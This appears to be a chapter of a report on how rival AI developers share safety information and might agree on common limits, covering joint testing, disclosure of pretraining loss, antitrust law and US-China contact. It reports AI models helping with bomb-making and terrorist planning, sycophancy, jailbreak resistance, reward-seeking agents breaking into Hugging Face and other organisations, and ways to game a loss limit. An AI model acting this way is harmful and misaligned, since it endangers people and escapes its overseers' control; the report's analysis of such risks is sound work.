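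Anthropic had a version of Claude play the user in more than a thousand long simulated conversations, and another copy of Claude scored the results, usually without knowing which model it was judging. Bowman and colleagues found no model "egregiously misaligned". But GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users with plainly harmful tasks, including planning terrorist attacks and making bombs, and a simple direct request was usually enough. OpenAI's o3 did as well as or better than Anthropic's models. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, and all the models sometimes encouraged users who seemed delusional.

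In OpenAI's tests, the Claude models were the best at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting attempts to get around their safety training. On questions designed to provoke false answers, the Claude models refused up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more things up.

These results are a poor basis for ranking the two companies. Human testers had found some of OpenAI's attacks while testing OpenAI's own models, and other models may have different weaknesses. Anthropic's scores depended on which 250 scenarios it chose. The exchange was more useful for finding blind spots. OpenAI wrote that most of Anthropic's tests matched its existing priorities but some covered behaviour it did not normally examine, such as a model reporting apparent wrongdoing to outsiders. It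 is hard to tell whether the exchange made any model safer, because OpenAI released GPT-5, with improvements in several of the same areas, before the results came out.

Tests like these also depend on goodwill between competitors. *Wired* reported that August that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service. This happened after the testing but before the results were published. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests. A commercial dispute therefore need not end this kind of cooperation, at least for products that anyone can buy. Rivals would find it much harder to agree to test each other's internal models, which pose more of the danger and reveal more about a company's lead.

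### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share three kinds of information: flaws in models or their safeguards, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and model abilities that could endanger the public. The members share this information among themselves, so outsiders see little of it.

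The clearest public evidence that developers use the Forum concerns distillation, which is training one model on another's answers. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share information about Chinese companies' attempts to distill their models. Sharing this information helps keep dangerous abilities from spreading, but it also protects the three companies' revenue, so it is weak evidence that they would share something embarrassing.

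The break-ins of 2026 were a better test, because all four developers whose models broke into other organisations' systems belonged to the Forum. Yet Anthropic began searching its records only after OpenAI's public announcement. Google may have privately warned the other members before it publicly disclosed its own incidents in September, but none of them has mentioned it.

Companies find it easier to issue a joint warning when it reveals none of their methods and they all need the same remedy. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #197* that Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had jointly urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography. Several of these companies compete fiercely, but all depend on secure communications.

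### What OpenAI revealed about its progress

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI gave its rivals the record of its pretraining loss, a more sensitive disclosure. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast body of text. The model assigns a probability to every possible token. Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions.

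Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and it is easier to picture. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss, measured on some of its own code that it had kept out of the training data.

| Loss | Perplexity | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|---|
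| 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4 could reason usefully step by step |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | A model began solving open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | New abilities that nobody can yet name |

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, stressed that nobody had known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. Rivals could learn from the figures how good OpenAI's base models were, but not how the company had made them. Pachocki attributed the rapid recent gains mostly to long-term research and spending on computing power, and less to automation, although AI had contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models.

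METR analysed the figures two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), fitting two straight lines to the losses of 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the new one.

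The second line is based on less than a year of releases, and it dates models by their release, so a change in how long OpenAI holds models before releasing them would alter the slope. The researcher Toby Ord also worried that the shape of the curve might come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubted this but noted that OpenAI had tested on only a small amount of text and may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens.

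### The proposal for common limits

Pachocki wanted developers to use loss, along with other measures, to decide when to stop. They would agree on a first limit and promise not to cross it until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. His example of a milestone was a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning, which he expected to become less reliable. Once the milestone was reached, the developers would agree on the next limit. He did not propose a number or a date for the first limit, as PYMNTS pointed out in *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

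To use such a limit, developers need figures they can compare. Microsoft, for example, tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's test text, with OpenAI's permission, and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison worked because both companies divide text into tokens the same way. Other developers divide text differently, and few would let rivals see a test set taken from their private code.

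Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and called loss an excellent research tool, but thought it had serious drawbacks as a limit. The main one is that loss measures only pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning to teach the model to solve problems and carry out tasks, which can make it much more capable without changing its loss.

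*Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many tests.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed to stop at a loss of 0.89, they would have ruled out GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model.

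A limit on loss could also push developers towards a riskier kind of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlighted two of Anthropic's concerns, that companies would try to get more out of reinforcement learning and that they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train. Reinforcement learning with badly designed rewards can teach a model to seek a high score by any available means, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. A developer could also game the limit, for example by leaving code out of pretraining and teaching it later, so that the base model predicted code badly.

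Kaplan therefore preferred to combine several measures. According to IT之家, these included capability tests after all training is complete, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, evidence of how much AI is speeding up research, and a waiting period before a developer uses a new model to build the next one. Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 calculations. California's SB 53 counts a model as a frontier model only above that amount, which suggests that laws based on computing power alone may miss some very capable systems. Rules based on loss would at least account for improvements from better algorithms.

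### Whether disclosure calms a race or spurs it

Race models suggest that letting developers see one another's progress could make them either less careful or more careful. If developers see that they are nearly level and think the next step will decide the race, they have more reason to cut corners. If they expect to keep responding to one another, they can hold back more safely when each can see what the others are doing.

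Encouragingly, Microsoft and Anthropic both published figures within two weeks of OpenAI's disclosure. Askell and colleagues had hoped rivals would increase their openness in small steps, much like this. Mowshowitz had thought American securities law might keep Anthropic silent until 14 December, when restrictions following its stock-market listing would end, but it published ten days earlier. One company's disclosure also makes it harder for others to refuse. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quoted, argued that OpenAI's decision to publish showed that the figures could not be very commercially sensitive.

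But the same figures could encourage a competitor to speed up. OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then began falling quickly. A rival that had moved money from pretraining to reinforcement learning now has a reason to move some of it back, even though OpenAI did not explain how it made the gains. Microsoft also showed that it was close behind one of OpenAI's recent models. It is too early to tell which effect is stronger, because companies plan large training runs months ahead and none has yet had to choose between a common limit and its next model.

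Common limits would also require trust in each company's self-reported figures. Anthropic's latest promises raise the same difficulty. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research aimed at making later models more capable. In *Same Song, New Ticker*, the blog Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside the company had seen the original start date or would see when training began, and that Anthropic would decide for itself which work counted as safety research and was exempt from the 14-day wait.

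The blog also found some evidence in Anthropic's favour. The company's share prospectus, filed in October, had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits, so the author believed that Anthropic had postponed something. Evaluators inside the company could check the dates more directly, which would give rivals a reason to believe a delay was real without seeing the plan for the model.

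### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader could also share some of its knowledge with a trailing rival in return for the rival giving up a dangerous line of work. Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager modelled this bargain in *The IAEA Solution* (2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and inspects their facilities to check that they are not diverting material to weapons. The bargain can fail if the gap between the two sides is too small or too large.

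A simplified calculation, separate from their model, shows how this can happen. Suppose that winning the race is worth 1 to either side, and that the laggard's chance of winning falls steadily from 50% when it is level with the leader to zero when it is 24 months behind. The leader offers peaceful technology that is worth 0.3 to the laggard and reduces the leader's own payoff by 0.1. If the laggard cheats, it loses the 0.3 but can use what it has learned to save six months in the race.

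| Laggard is behind by | Its chance of winning without a bargain | Its chance if it cheats | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 37.5% | 50% | It would cheat, so there is no bargain |
| 12 months | 25% | 37.5% | It would cheat, so there is no bargain |
| 18 months | 12.5% | 25% | The bargain holds |
| 24 months | 0% | 12.5% | The leader has no reason to offer |

With these numbers, the bargain works only if the gap is between about 16 and 19 months. The laggard won't give up if the gap is smaller, because it has too good a chance of winning, and the leader's help would improve that chance. If the gap is larger, the leader has little to fear and would be giving help in return for restraint it does not need. If a laggard that cheated would save only two months by using the shared knowledge, the range widens to about 12 to 19 months.

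A leader therefore does best to offer knowledge that is valuable in itself but of little use for the dangerous work. This was difficult with nuclear technology. Canada supplied India with a research reactor on the understanding that India would use it peacefully, and India used plutonium from it for its first nuclear test in 1974. An AI developer, by contrast, can offer access to a model through an API and withdraw it if the other side cheats. But the recipient might use the model's answers to train its own model, or use the model to help with its research.

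Secrecy makes this kind of bargain harder. A leader that believed its rival was 18 months behind would offer help, but if an internal model put the rival only 12 months behind, the rival would take the help and keep racing. The leading American companies may also be too close for such a trade, since a company a few months behind still has a good chance of coming first.

### What competition law allows

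Companies that agree to slow down together may break the law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts generally condemn agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output, whatever the companies' motives. They judge most exchanges of information case by case, by their effect on competition.

Technical warnings carry the least legal risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Reports of a model escaping its test environment are similar, since they need not mention prices, customers or release plans. Even so, uncertainty about antitrust law was limiting what the companies told one another, according to Bloomberg's report on distillation.

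A common limit on loss is much riskier, because the companies would be agreeing not to make a better product. Arguing that the limit is for safety may not be a sufficient defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work, and the court replied that the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide that competition is harmful. But companies can lawfully join in asking the government to impose a limit on all of them.

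In September 2026 Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let developers discuss safety. Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Altman is right about incident reports and tests like those of 2025, which companies have already shared without a waiver. Amodei's request makes more sense for an agreement on the pace of development.

Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They alleged that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development. Under American law, similar statements are not enough without evidence of an agreement. But the case gives company lawyers a reason to discourage even public statements, which are the easiest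 kind of coordination for outsiders to watch.

In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reported that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A broad exemption might protect a deal among the leading companies to keep challengers out or charge customers more. Regulators could instead say which exchanges they consider harmless, and a company can already ask the Justice Department whether it intends to challenge a particular plan. But guidance does not bind private plaintiffs, so the subscribers could have sued even if regulators had approved of everything the companies did.

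### Contact between the United States and China

An agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese ones. Hindustan Times questioned whether developers of open-weight models, several of the best of which are in China, would accept a shared limit on perplexity. If they refused, American companies that kept to the limit would give up part of their lead. Any limit covering both countries would therefore have to involve both governments.

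Rival states have sometimes shared safety techniques. In the early 1960s the United States developed electronic locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. It let the Soviet Union know about the idea, since an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. In the 1990s it declined to give China similar technology, partly for fear of revealing too much about its own weapons. A government can describe the general idea of a lock without revealing much, but engineers may have to discuss the weapon itself to make the lock work. AI developers face the same problem if others can't use a safety technique without learning how its developer trains a model.

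In May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first formal talks on the risks of AI. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, the two governments announced a hotline for AI incidents. It requires less of them than a limit on development would, because neither has to reveal its methods or slow down.

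The attack on Hugging Face shows how a hotline might help. For five days after the company disclosed the intrusion, the public did not know whose agents had carried it out. If the agents had broken into a Chinese bank or power company, the Chinese government might have mistaken the intrusion for a deliberate American attack and retaliated. The US government could have used a hotline to explain promptly that an American company had lost control of a test.

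But Washington could not have sent that message until OpenAI had found out what its agents had done, which took until 20 July, and told the government. Beijing depends on its own companies in the same way. Beijing would also have to believe the explanation, which a government could offer just as easily after a deliberate attack. The other government may also refuse to talk. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined.
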